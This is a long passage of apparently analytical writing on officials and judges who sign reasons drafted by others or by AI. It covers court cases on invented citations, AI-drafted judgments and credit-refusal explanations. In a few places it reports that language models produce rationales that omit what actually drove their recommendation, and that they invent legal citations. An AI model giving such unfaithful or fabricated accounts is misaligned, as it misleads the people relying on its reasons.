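Officials signed other people's reasoning long before AI, and courts have often allowed it. Mavis Baker, a Jamaican woman, had lived in Canada for years without permission and had four children there. She asked to apply for permanent residence without leaving the country. An immigration officer refused in a letter that gave no reasons. When her lawyer asked for them, the department sent the notes of a junior officer who had reviewed the file. In *Baker v Canada* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada held that fairness required written reasons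 in a case so important to the person concerned, and that the junior officer's notes counted as those reasons. But the Court set the refusal aside because the notes gave a strong impression of bias against her.

A court could probably treat a machine's draft as the reasons for a decision, as the court in *Baker* did with notes that the senior officer had not written. It was enough that the notes were the best available account of why the department refused. Treating a draft this way might even help claimants, who could read it, find its faults and hold the agency to it, much as Baker's lawyers did with the notes.

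But the junior officer had read the file, and his notes recorded what he thought of it. They explained his recommendation, which helped explain the refusal. The experiments with planted hints found that a language model's rationale can omit whatever produced its recommendation. Baker's lawyers discovered the apparent bias because the junior officer had written down his opinions of her. A system that recommended refusal because of something equally objectionable might produce a polite draft about her finances. If a court accepted that draft as the agency's reasons, those reasons might meet the justification standard without telling her why she was refused.

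Pasquale gives two arguments against the reply that the system is just another clerk, writing memos for the referee as a recent law graduate might. First, a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world she has some experience of, whereas a language model only predicts the next piece of text. He thinks a ruling should reflect real intellectual and emotional engagement with a case, and a model has no felt experience from which to understand what losing would mean for the claimant. Second, the comparison may be irrelevant, because where the law requires the decision-maker to engage with the claimant's own documents, she could not leave that to a human clerk either.

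The argument from experience is less convincing. A model writes by predicting text, but that does not settle how well it applies the law to a file. And if the referee has heard the claimant and understands what is at stake, it is unclear why the drafter must understand it too. The argument from the duty to consider is stronger because it would hold even if the drafts were excellent. But it applies only where the law imposes such a duty, and in much of government, as *Baker* illustrates, the law lets one official rely on another's work.

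Pasquale accepts that some decisions don't need a human reasoner. When a camera has filmed a driver passing a red light, a short description of the recording is enough explanation. A decision about a fishing licence doesn't need a long written explanation either, as long as there is a person to appeal to. He thinks such simple, low-stakes decisions are fairly rare.

### In defence of the rubber stamp

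Adam Samaha, another American law professor, is more tolerant of rubber-stamping. His article *Rubber Stamps* (2025; abstract in Notice & Comment's *Ad Law Reading Room*) argues that the case against it in government is surprisingly limited. In a review for Jotwell, Daniel Walters explains the idea by distinguishing formal authority from actual power. The official with formal authority signs the decision, and whoever has actual power does the work and makes the choice. An official who delegates openly gives both to the same person, while one who rubber-stamps gives away the power but keeps the authority.

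Signing drafts without studying each one closely can be a reasonable response to overload. The law may give one official more decisions than she can study, and the legislature may refuse to pay for more staff. If her subordinates are competent, she can sign most of their work and save her attention for the cases that need it. Making her think hard about every file would keep claimants waiting longer and might not improve the results. In Nevada, people waited months for appeals during the pandemic, some without money for rent. A reliable system that got benefits to them sooner would have helped them more than a referee's carefully written decision.

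Walters is less sure that rubber stamps compare well with the alternatives. If the signature adds no scrutiny, the agency could save a step by openly giving the decision to whoever really makes it. Actually reviewing the work takes longer. Observers also cannot tell what the official considered, if anything.

Samaha's argument defends the arrangement without giving the official who signs any reasons beyond her trust in the source. She can truthfully say that she trusted it, but a ruling written as though she had weighed the evidence would mislead the claimant. The defence is also weaker when a claim is denied, because the claimant then needs a reason she can challenge. A claimant who wins rarely needs to know why, though in a contested unemployment case the employer may.

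Samaha also lists ways to discourage rubber-stamping, and the effective ones tend to be expensive. They include "thoughtfulness audits", which check whether officials have really considered their decisions, and making officials explain themselves live. Less expensive measures, such as requiring a personal signature or a waiting period, do little. He warns that cheap machines for writing reasons make rubber-stamping "easier to hide and harder to stop". Nevada's main safeguard, the referee's signature, does little unless the department also finds out what referees do before they sign.

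### Visa refusals and the Chinook tool

Canada's immigration department has used a tool called Chinook since 2018 to help visa officers process large numbers of applications. It arranges information from many files in a spreadsheet and can supply standard wording for an officer's refusal notes. The department says Chinook contains no AI and makes no decisions. Applicants have argued that refusals produced this way are not really an officer's work.

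In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), an Iranian applicant who had been refused a work permit made this argument in the Federal Court. Justice Brown accepted, contrary to the department's description, that AI had helped to assemble material for the decision, but he held that this was irrelevant. The evidence was that an officer had made the decision, and the court had to judge from the record whether the process was fair and the decision reasonable. Later rulings of the same court have generally taken this approach, so an applicant has to identify a flaw in the reasons or the procedure and cannot succeed just by pointing to the use of Chinook.

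An officer can use a tool that sorts files and still exercise their own judgement, and a court that struck down every decision involving software would strike down most decisions. The Supreme Court of Canada has also made the review of reasons fairly demanding. It held in *Vavilov* (2019) that the reasons a decision-maker gives must themselves justify the decision, even if the decision could be justified on other grounds. A court therefore cannot normally uphold a poorly explained decision by supplying better reasons.

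Even so, *Haghshenas* mostly applies the justification standard. *Vavilov* leaves the same gap as the American *Chenery* rule, since a program can supply the reasons before the officer clicks "refuse". If the standard wording fits the file, the refusal will look reasonable whether the officer chose the wording because it expressed her view or just because it was there. An applicant who suspects the latter would need evidence of how she worked, which the reasons will rarely contain.

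### Citations that did not exist

In *Horvath v Canada*, decided on 3 November 2026, Justice Grant of the Federal Court asked where a sentence in a tribunal's ruling had come from. Dezso Horvath had received refugee protection in 2016. The tribunal, the Refugee Protection Division, cancelled it in 2024 after the government learned of a Hungarian case against him for harassing a former partner. He says he had not known of the charge and that the police force he once worked for had invented it. The main legal question was whether harassment was a "serious" crime of the kind that excludes someone from refugee status. The tribunal member quoted the Federal Court as saying that Canadian courts had consistently held that it was. Mach (2026) reports in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status* that the member named no case and that Justice Grant found no such quotation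 in the court's rulings.

The government's lawyer had noticed the problem and attributed it to a typing error. Grant disagreed, because the quotation appeared to settle the very point that the member had to decide. A missing reference to a real case, or an accurate paraphrase of settled law, would not have troubled him. According to Fleury (2026), in *Jurisprudence fantôme à la SPR*, the judge wrote that he had no idea how the quotation had arisen or, more importantly, what part it had played in the member's decision. He held that this undermined the ruling. Because of this and other errors, such as ignoring Horvath's actual sentence of 180 hours of community work, he sent the case to a different decision-maker.

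Nobody has proved that AI wrote the quotation, and the judge did not infer that it had. Horvath's lawyer, Peter Ivanyi, told Mach that AI use never came up in the proceedings. He doubts that AI was involved and thinks the member carelessly misread some of the many cases the government had submitted. The tribunal's parent body tells its members not to use AI in their work. An invented citation does not prove that a language model was used, even though the two are now closely associated, because people also misremember and misquote.

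A state tax officer in Gujarat, in western India, ruled against Faiz Enterprise, a firm whose tax registration the authorities had cancelled. Kanoi (2026), in *Gujarat HC Quashes GST Orders Over AI-Cited Non-Existent Judgments*, lists three judgments that the officer relied on. One did not exist, and the other two had different citations and did not apply to the dispute. On 13 August 2026 the Gujarat High Court inferred from this that he seemed to have relied exclusively on AI-generated case law. Bar and Bench reported in *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders* (2026) that the officer then apologised in an affidavit and admitted using AI to draft the order. He was still on probation and blamed his inexperience. On 20 August the court set the order aside so that the authorities could consider the matter again.

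The same court had drawn a similar inference in February without an admission. Its order, reproduced in Tax Heal's *Judicial Warning* (2026), concerned a more senior tax official who had rejected four of the defences raised by the company Marhabba Overseas. He had credited one judgment to the wrong High Court, and the real ruling favoured the taxpayer. Other judgments he cited had nothing to do with his points. The judges wrote that he "appears" to have followed AI-generated citations without reading the cases, and temporarily suspended his order. The inference is plausible, but the errors alone don't establish it, because an official who copied citations from an old memo without reading the cases could have made some of the same mistakes.

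Whether an invented citation gave an official a genuine reason depends less on who invented it than on whether the official relied on it. If the Canadian member cancelled Horvath's status because they believed that courts had consistently treated harassment as serious, that belief was their motivating reason, although it was false. It might also meet the endorsement standard, if learning the truth would have changed the member's mind. If the member had already decided and wanted an authority to cite in the ruling, the quotation was a post hoc rationalization. Grant could not tell which had happened, and sensibly refused to give the tribunal the benefit of the doubt.

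### Drafts without mistakes

These officials were caught because the citations were wrong. If the AI had given the Gujarat officer three real judgments that supported his order, he could have pasted them in without reading them, and the firm's lawyer would have found nothing to complain about. An accurate draft that an official signs unread looks just like one that the official studied and agreed with. Better systems will therefore make rubber-stamping less harmful but harder to detect. Even errors can last a while before anyone acts on them. The Faiz case had already been through an internal appeal in May 2026, and in Canada the government's own lawyer had seen that something was wrong.

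Two days before the Gujarat judgment, the state's tax administration issued instructions on AI, and the court warned that violating them would be contempt. Officers must check every legal authority an AI tool finds against an official source. If the tool paraphrases a judgment, they must find the original paragraph and reproduce it. LiveLaw's *AI-Generated Case Laws In Tax Order* (2026) describes the court's approach as strict verification and human oversight.

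An officer who has to look up the paragraph he cites should catch false citations. He will probably read the passage too, and may discover that it does not support his decision while he can still change his mind. The instructions also require each order to record that the officer applied his own mind to the law and the facts. This requirement is much easier to evade, because a language model can write that statement for him.

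Evidence of how officials work would be harder to fake. An agency could keep the AI's draft alongside the signed version and record which documents the official opened and for how long. Nevada could ask its referees to write a few lines after each hearing, before they see the draft, saying which witnesses they believed and how they were inclined to rule. It could also occasionally put a deliberately faulty draft in a referee's queue and intercept the ruling before it reached a claimant. A referee who signed a ruling for the wrong side would be much like the people who explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected, except that the department would find out in time to correct the ruling.

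## Court judgments written with AI

A judge usually has to give fuller reasons than a benefits office does. In the Argentine province of Chubut, the constitution requires judges to give logical and legal grounds for their rulings, and anyone convicted of a crime can have a higher court review those grounds. In 2025 an appeal court there annulled a conviction because it could not tell whether part of the reasoning was the judge's or a chatbot's. The province's highest court reversed that decision five months later.

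### A line left in a conviction

In June 2025 a judge sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison. La Nación's *The judge in Esquel who used Chat to draft a sentence* (2025) identified the judge as Carlos Rogelio Richeri. He found that the man had broken into a flat in the town of Esquel and stolen 2,000 pesos and 400 dollars. The case relied heavily on recordings from nearby security cameras. A police officer had recognised the defendant in them, and a forensic expert had compared them with photographs of him and his car.

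The defence wanted both men's reports thrown out. It said that it had seen no records of how the police obtained the recordings, and that the expert's report was dated later than the examination date the defence had been given. Richeri rejected these objections in point IV of his judgment. Just above the heading for that point was the line "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

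The defence had not complained about AI, but the appeal judges noticed the line when they looked up how Richeri had dealt with the objections. The Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel annulled the conviction in *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025) and ordered a new trial before another judge. Two months before the conviction, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut's *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025) had allowed judges to use AI for ideas and drafts, as long as they checked the results and did not delegate decisions.

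The appeal judges could not establish how Richeri had used the assistant. Judge Zacchino thought he might have written the section himself and had the assistant tidy it up, or entered the facts and let the assistant work out the legal answer. The word "re-edited" suggests the former but does not prove it. Richeri had not disclosed which tool he used or what he asked it to do. The words "without citations" raised a further problem, because readers could no longer check where the arguments came from. Judge Dal Verme suspected that Richeri might have removed the citations to make the text look like his own. He held that reasons of unknown origin were no better than bare assertions, which Chubut's law does not accept as grounds.

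Dal Verme also asked whether the chatbot had access to information about the defendant's earlier convictions for property offences, and whether that could have biased its assessment of the evidence. The convictions, like the unsupported fraud note in the benefits file, could have influenced the text without appearing in it.

The appeal judges also looked for Richeri's reasoning elsewhere. When he announced his verdict in court, before issuing the written judgment, he had said that the disputed evidence was valid but had not explained why. Judge Estefanía noticed that point IV ended by saying he had accepted the evidence for the assessment he "developed" in the pages that followed. She took the past tense to suggest that he had weighed the evidence before considering its validity, but it may just refer to the verdict he had already announced.

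A factual error is better evidence of how carefully Richeri read the text. Point IV says that the recordings were played at the trial, but Zacchino pointed out in a footnote that they were not. Richeri had presided over the trial, so he should have known this. The mistake suggests that he did not read point IV closely before he signed it, though it does not prove that the chatbot decided anything.

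### The highest court's answer

The prosecutors appealed and won on 13 March 2026. In *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, the province's highest court, held that appeal courts review a judge's stated reasons, not how the judge arrived at them. It reasoned that deliberations are secret and that requiring judges to account for every source they consult would threaten judicial independence. Judges must follow the AI directives, but breaking them voids a judgment only if it substantially harms a constitutional guarantee or actually prejudices a party. Being unable to reconstruct how a judge wrote a ruling proves neither. The court sent the case to a new appeal panel to decide the defence's original complaints.

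This is close to the justification standard, with a presumption that the reasons belong to whoever signed them. There is a good case for a rule like this, because judges have always used textbooks, colleagues' advice and assistants' drafts, and without one, losing parties could demand to see all of that material.

But the same ruling says that public confidence depends on judges reaching every decision through their own reasoning, and that human control must be real, critical and exercised before the court issues the judgment. If deliberation is secret, an appeal court has little means of checking whether the judge met these requirements. The new panel can still examine point IV, and the defence had complained that nobody showed the recordings. That kind of review can catch a false statement, but if an argument is sound, it can't reveal that the judge never considered it.

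### Copying from one side

Canadian courts faced a similar question before chatbots existed. *Cojocaru v British Columbia Women's Hospital* concerned a child who suffered brain damage at birth. The trial judge found for the family. Mondaq's *Judicial cut and paste as acceptable as ever* reports that he copied 321 of the judgment's 368 paragraphs from the family's written submissions without saying so.

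British Columbia's appeal court ordered a new trial. As rulelaw (2013) recounts, the majority held that a reasonable observer could not be persuaded that the judge had examined all the evidence and reached his own conclusions. In 2013 the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously disagreed. It presumed that judges act with integrity and impartially, so it assumed that this judge had thought independently unless a party showed otherwise with strong evidence.

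York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013) describes the test as whether a reasonable person would conclude from the judgment that the judge had failed to consider the issues and decide them independently and impartially. Copying alone does not prove this, even without attribution. Nobody expects a judgment to be original, and a judge who agrees with a party's argument may have no reason to reword it. There were also signs that this judge had thought about the case. According to the University of Hong Kong's account, he did not accept all of the family's submissions and discussed some issues in his own words.

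The judgment was still open to ordinary review despite the presumption. According to Slaw's *Judicial Copying in Reasons for Judgment Isn't Wrong of Itself* (2013), the Supreme Court then considered the merits and upheld the judgment against only one of the defendants.

A judge who copies from both sides can also fail to explain the decision, because setting out two opposing arguments does not show why one of them should win. In *University of Alberta v Chang* (2012), the judgments consisted of passages taken word for word from both parties' arguments. ABlawg (2012) reports that Alberta's appeal court sent the disputes back for "a proper adjudication".

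*Cojocaru* would probably protect many judgments drafted with AI, but copying a party's submissions differs from copying a chatbot's answer in ways that matter to the test. The judge in *Cojocaru* knew that the family's lawyers were arguing for their client, and the hospital's lawyers had been able to answer them. Anyone could compare the judgment with the submissions and see what the judge had changed or rejected. The parties in Esquel never saw the chatbot's text separately, so they could neither answer it nor find Richeri's changes. If a judge kept the AI's draft, a court could look for the same signs of independent thought as in *Cojocaru*.

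### Asking ChatGPT after deciding

In Colombia, Judge Juan Manuel Padilla asked ChatGPT legal questions about an autistic boy's right to health care when he ruled on an appeal on 30 January 2023. The boy's mother had sought an exemption from the fees for his medical care, as well as help with transport to his therapy. Mi Manizales del Alma (2024) reports that Padilla included both the questions and the answers in his reasons. In a radio interview quoted in La Página's *Resuelven en Colombia el primer caso jurídico con la ayuda de robot*, he said that such tools could make it easier to write texts but were not meant to replace judges.

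Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*. It found that ChatGPT had not replaced the judge, because Padilla had consulted it after reaching his decision and working out the reasons for it. The Court accepted that judges may use AI for administrative work and for tasks such as correcting or summarising text, but not in place of their own reasoning when they interpret facts, assess evidence, give reasons or decide a case. It also ordered the body that administers the courts to send the ruling to every judge in the country.

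The Court was applying something like the causal standard. ChatGPT's answers could not have led to a decision that Padilla had already made. But that also means they were not his motivating reasons, so printing them as part of his grounds made the judgment a less accurate account of why he decided the case that way. Because he labelled them, readers could set them aside and ask whether his other reasons were enough, which they could not do with Richeri's point IV.

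A judge could claim to have decided before consulting a chatbot when it had in fact persuaded him. The order of events is usually hard to verify, but occasionally a document reveals it. In a later Colombian criminal case, a court uploaded a signed draft judgment, apparently by mistake, while the trial was still going on. El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial* reports that the draft already contained conclusions about the defendant's guilt, and that parts of it showed that AI had been used to structure the analysis of the evidence. The Supreme Court gave the case to another judge because the draft raised reasonable doubts about the court's neutrality, as it would have done even if a person had written all of it.

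### Drafts that nobody checked

Two American federal judges withdrew rulings in July 2025 after lawyers found serious errors in them. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a shareholders' lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. His opinion contained invented quotations and misdescribed earlier cases. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in schools. His order named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law.

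Both judges explained what had happened in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October. Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Each said his chambers had released the draft before doing its usual checks.

As far as their letters show, neither judge asked an AI how to rule. They relied on drafts by their staff, as American judges often do, without knowing that the staff had used AI. A judge who has discussed a case with a clerk can reasonably expect the clerk's draft to reflect that discussion, but a sentence from ChatGPT may reflect nothing that either of them thought. Wingate's corrected order reached the same result as the first. This is consistent with him having had good reasons from the start, but it also means that the errors in the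 published reasons made no difference to the outcome.

In August 2026, Menzi Fakude, a commissioner at South Africa's state labour arbitration body, ruled that six former Post Office workers could pursue unfair dismissal claims. The Post Office was in business rescue, a legal process that protects a struggling company from most lawsuits, but Fakude relied on a Constitutional Court judgment that supposedly made an exception for labour claims. Broughton (2026) reports in *Labour Court Slams CCMA Commissioner for Relying On AI Hallucination* that the judgment does not exist and that its citation belongs to a case about immigration and spousal visas.

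Acting Judge Sean Snyman of the Labour Court halted the arbitration in October. He inferred that Fakude had used AI "in seeking to find substantiation for his reasoning". As with the invented quotation in Horvath's case, it is unclear whether the citation led to the ruling or was added to support it. Snyman did not need to settle this, because the law barred the workers' claims either way. He held that an arbitrator who uses AI for research must confirm that a judgment exists and then read it to see what the court decided.

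### Where courts draw the line

In March 2026 the newspaper La Presse reported that a Quebec judge's decision had cited cases that did not exist. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026) describes guidelines for judges that the province's courts jointly adopted in September. Judges may use generative AI to correct, revise, rephrase or translate text they have already written, to find information in specified sources and to do some administrative work. They may not use it to analyse facts, assess evidence or credibility, do substantive legal reasoning, decide the outcome or draft the reasons. They remain responsible for everything they sign, and "no error can be attributed to the tool used".

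The guidelines apply this ban to any use whose purpose or effect is to decide the case or formulate the reasons. Including effects makes sense because AI can influence a judge who wanted only stylistic help. A request to make a paragraph clearer might turn "the witness was probably mistaken" into "the witness was not credible". The judge may accept the change because it reads well, and the losing party will then have to challenge a finding the judge never made. Judges would have to compare each revision with their own version to rule this out.

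In practice, judges can currently submit little for revision, because the guidelines warn them not to give AI tools draft judgments or notes on current cases, and no approved secure tool is available yet. The guidelines are also recommendations, according to the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), so breaking them would not necessarily void a judgment. Finding Richeri's line in a Quebec ruling would not even prove a breach, because "re-edited" could describe the permitted kind of revision.

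Before adopting the guidelines, Quebec's Superior Court gave 22 volunteer judges AI assistants for 98 days. The assistants revised and translated text, checked citations and looked up legislation, but were not authorised to draft judgments or interpret the law. According to the court's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026), none of the judges reported that AI had influenced a decision, and 84 per cent of the 19 who answered the final survey said that their professional autonomy was preserved. The restrictions make it plausible that AI did not influence their decisions, but the judges' answers cannot establish this because, as the trolley experiments found, people are poor at noticing how advice affects them.

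A similar draft rule for courts in the Argentine province of Buenos Aires would stop AI from issuing judgments or weighing evidence, according to La Noticia 1's *La Corte bonaerense presentó un reglamento sobre el uso de la IA* (2026).

Río Negro, the province north of Chubut, allows much more use of AI. Its judiciary built a system for cases in which public bodies pursue unpaid taxes and some fines. The system checks the defendant's details and the amount claimed, makes sure there are no bankruptcy or inheritance proceedings, and prepares the judgment for a judge to sign. BarilocheOpina's *El 79% de las sentencias se elaboró con asistencia de IA* (2026) reports that Río Negro's administrative courts used the system to produce 3,461 of their 4,373 rulings in the first half of 2026.

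The courts justify using AI mainly by its speed. Processing a file used to take about an hour and now takes about three minutes, and the average case now takes less than three working days, down from six and a half days. New cases had also more than tripled in a year. The judge remains responsible for each decision.

Under Quebec's guidelines, a judge could not let AI draft these judgments. Yet in a simple case, nothing seems to be lost by allowing it. If the tax agency has certified a debt and nothing in the records prevents enforcement, any judge would give the same short reasons, and the debtor can check each of them. A judge who signs is deferring to the system's checks, and could honestly say so. Pasquale's example of the driver filmed passing a red light is similar. The arrangement is harder to defend if a debtor says she has already paid or never received notice, because someone then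 has to judge whether to believe her. The 79 per cent figure does not measure how often judges change or reject the drafts, which would better indicate whether they read them.

### Judges who decide by hunch

These rules assume that judges normally reason their way to a decision. Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, denied this in *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929). He wrote that he would review all the material in a case, brood over it and wait for a hunch about the right outcome. A judge, he said, then looks for legal rules that will justify this outcome to himself and his critics. If Hutcheson was right, a judge's published reasons are not what led to the decision, so having a chatbot write them afterwards changes very little.

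Experiments on choice blindness, in which people fluently explained choices they had not made, give the objection some support. The objection also helps explain why courts avoid asking how judges reached their decisions. Appeal courts might have to annul many judgments if they annulled every one whose reasons came after its conclusion.

But if judges decide by hunch, it matters whose hunch it is. Hutcheson trusted his because he was an experienced judge who had studied the case. Judge Estefanía made a similar argument in the Esquel ruling, where she quoted Jerome Frank, an American judge who shared Hutcheson's scepticism about legal logic. Frank held that a judge's most important task is to choose the premises, meaning the principles to apply and the facts to accept. Estefanía concluded that a judge must do this personally. Hutcheson's account may therefore excuse a judge who gets help writing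 up a hunch, but not one who had no view of the case until the chatbot supplied one.

In *The Judicial Decision* (1961), the philosopher Richard Wasserstrom gave a more general reply by distinguishing how someone reaches a conclusion from how they justify it. Suppose a scientist finds a vaccine by writing possible formulas on slips of paper and drawing one from a hat. This would be a strange way to discover a vaccine, but we would still find out whether it works by testing it. Similarly, a judge's hunch does not make a decision arbitrary if the judge can then show that the law supports it. On this view, a judgment is not meant to describe the judge's thoughts, so it is not false merely because the hunch came first.

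Wasserstrom's reply favours the justification standard less than it first seems to, because justifying a conclusion is also something a judge does. An argument is equally good whoever wrote it, but a judge who tests a hunch has to be prepared to give it up, just as a scientist who tests a vaccine has to be prepared to find that it fails. American judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they could not find a sound argument for the result they wanted and had to reconsider. A judge who is prepared to reconsider in this way meets the endorsement standard, even if the hunch came before the reasons.

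A chatbot makes this test easier to pass. When Krügel and colleagues asked ChatGPT about the trolley problem, it argued both sides. A judge who asks it to justify a conviction will probably get a plausible argument, and may get an equally plausible one if he asks it to justify an acquittal. So even if the hunch is the judge's own, he may no longer get any warning that it is wrong. He would have to check the argument himself by looking up the cases and comparing each claim with the evidence.

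The reverse arrangement fits Wasserstrom's account better. Suppose an AI suggests that the recordings in the Esquel case are inadmissible, and the judge then checks this against the rules and the evidence. The suggestion plays the same part as the slip of paper from the hat. If the judge would reject it on finding that the police had kept proper records, his reasons are his own even though the idea came from the AI. However, he may test a suggestion from a trusted system less strictly than his own hunch.

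If the AI supplies both the conclusion and the argument, and the judge signs without assessing either, Wasserstrom's reply defends only the written opinion. The judge is then like a scientist who draws a vaccine formula from a hat and publishes a machine's report of the tests without reading it. The vaccine may still work, and other scientists can repeat the tests before anyone receives it. A court's decision gets no such check unless someone appeals, and a convicted person may be in prison by then.

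An appeal is also a weaker check than it seems, because appeal courts commonly accept a trial judge's findings of fact on the grounds that the judge saw the witnesses and weighed their testimony. If the judge did not weigh the testimony, the appeal court has no good reason to accept the findings. Zacchino saw a related problem in Esquel. If the appeal judges had ruled on the defence's objections themselves, they might have been the first to consider them properly, and the defendant would have lost his right to have them considered a second time.

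A judge could justify his decision himself by asking the AI for two drafts, one for each side, and writing his own explanation of why one of them is wrong. Both drafts could be excellent, so he could not choose by how well they read. He would have to decide, for example, whether he believed three witnesses who said that the defendant was working in another town on the day of a break-in.

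## Credit scores and the right to contest a refusal

Lenders used formulas to make decisions long before judges could consult chatbots. A credit score combines facts about an applicant, such as how often she has missed a payment, into a number meant to predict whether she will repay. Many lenders refuse anyone whose score is too low, and American lenders must tell the applicants they refuse why. Lenders seem better able to explain a decision than a caseworker or a judge, because the facts that went into a score are known. But they give applicants only a few reasons drawn from the formula, not the formula itself, and they have some freedom in how they choose those reasons.

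### What an American lender has to disclose

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, religion and several other characteristics. It also requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific, principal reasons or tell her how to get them. Regulation B sets out the details, and the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official commentary on it. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender can choose how many reasons to give, though the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

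This is close to the causal standard, but it applies to the lender's procedure rather than to anyone's thoughts. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason for her low score, the letter must include "age of automobile", even if she cannot see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. The lender may not substitute a more sensible-sounding reason. However, it does not have to explain how or why a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short.

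The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) applied these rules to AI. It warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason on the bureau's sample form if their model had used something else. If a model marked someone down for her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be a lawful explanation, even if the lender saw her profession as a rough guide to her future earnings. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped could not just write "purchasing history" and would probably have to name the type of shop or goods. The CFPB's *Circular 2022-03* (2022) had already rejected the excuse that a model was too complicated for the lender to understand.

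Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). They were among 67 documents it withdrew that day while it reviewed its guidance, and the withdrawal is not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The withdrawal has a limited effect on lenders' duties because the circulars explained the law without adding to it, and the rule against ticking the nearest reason comes from the material attached to Regulation B. The National Consumer Law Center, which supports lawyers acting for consumers, has published advice on using the withdrawn documents in court (NCLC, 2025).

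The CFPB also amended Regulation B, with effect from 21 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) lists no changes to refusal notices, but the changes it does list affect what an applicant can do with one. For example, a woman might learn from her notice that the lender marks down her profession, in which most workers are women. Previously, she could have argued that this had a discriminatory effect, whatever the lender intended. The amended regulation no longer recognises that argument, although the law firm thinks it unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau. If they do, she will need evidence of the lender's intent, which a list of factors rarely provides.

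Colorado will soon require more than the federal rules do. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from 1 January 2027, banks there will have to disclose that they used AI, show a refused customer all the data the AI used, and give her a way to correct mistakes.

### One score, two explanations

Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 5 on this formula:

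score = 5 × years of credit history − 4 × tenths of credit limit used − 20 × missed payments

An applicant has two years of credit history, uses eight tenths of her limit and has missed one payment. She scores 10 − 32 − 20 = −42, and the lender refuses her.

To decide which of the three facts was the main reason, the lender has to compare her with someone else. Her borrowing took off the most points, but almost everyone borrows something, so part of that loss does not distinguish her from people the lender approves. Her short history added ten points, but a longer one would have added more.

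Under the CFPB's commentary, the lender may look for the factors on which she fell furthest below the average for either all applicants or those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Suppose the average applicant has eight years of credit history, uses 40% of the limit and has missed no payments, which gives a score of 24. The typical barely approved applicant has three years of history, uses 20% of the limit and has also missed no payments, which gives a score of 7.

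| | Points lost against the average applicant | Points lost against a barely approved applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 30 | 5 |
| Share of credit limit used | 16 | 24 |
| Missed payments | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 66 | 49 |

A lender that gives two reasons would cite her credit history and the missed payment under the first method, and her borrowing and the missed payment under the second. Both letters would be accurate and both methods are acceptable, but the first letter would probably lead her to wait a few years, and the second to pay off her cards.

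The formula doesn't determine which letter is right. It added up all three facts without ranking them, so the ranking played no part in the refusal. The facts did contribute to the refusal, which makes either letter better than a post hoc rationalization. But "the principal reason" depends on both the applicant and the comparison group. The first letter explains why she scored lower than most people, and the second explains why she scored lower than someone who was barely approved.

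The second comparison is probably more useful to someone who wants a loan, though it still doesn't show what changes would be enough for her to get one. If the missed payment were a recording error and were corrected, her score would rise to −22 and the lender would still refuse her. If she paid off all her debt but the missed payment stayed on her record, she would reach −10. With the error corrected and her borrowing down to one tenth of her limit, she would score 6 and pass. She would also pass if she changed nothing else and waited until she had 12 years of history.

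Explanations of this kind need only the pass mark, not a comparison group, although the lender still has to choose which changes to mention. They also show which single changes could have reversed the refusal. A long enough credit history could have done so, but clearing only her borrowing or only the missed payment could not. The missed payment contributed to the refusal, but the lender would have refused her without it. A letter citing only the missed payment would therefore meet the causal standard but fail the endorsement standard, like the caseworker's letter about declared income when a wrong-looking address would have led to the same refusal.

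### When the formula is too complex to read

In this formula, a missed payment lowers the score by 20 points whatever else is in the file. In a machine-learning model, the effect of one fact can depend on many others, so nobody can read the reasons directly from the model. Lenders can instead use Shapley values, which come from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's 1953 method for dividing the gains from cooperation among the participants.

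The calculation starts with a comparison applicant and replaces her facts with the real applicant's, one at a time, recording how much each change moves the score. The order of the changes can affect the result, so the method averages over every possible order. With the simple formula, order makes no difference. The Shapley values equal the figures in the table, so they depend on the choice of comparison applicant in the same way.

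Suppose the lender takes off another 12 points if someone has missed a payment and also uses more than half of her limit. Neither comparison applicant incurs this penalty. The calculation attributes the penalty to whichever of the two factors it changes second, so averaging over the two orders assigns six points to each. Against the average applicant, she now loses 30 points for her history, 22 for her borrowing and 26 for the missed payment. Against the barely approved one, she loses 5, 30 and 26, so the main reason still changes with the comparison. The equal split is also a convention for dividing a joint effect, because the model applied the 12 points as a single penalty.

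Real models can have hundreds of factors, which makes far too many orders to try, so lenders usually estimate the values from a sample or use a shortcut designed for their type of model. Changing facts one at a time can also produce people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years of credit history, and the model's score for such a person may mean very little. The CFPB warned in a 2022 circular that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible with some models. The CFPB has since withdrawn the circular, but lenders must still give accurate reasons.

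### The loan officer who reads out the list

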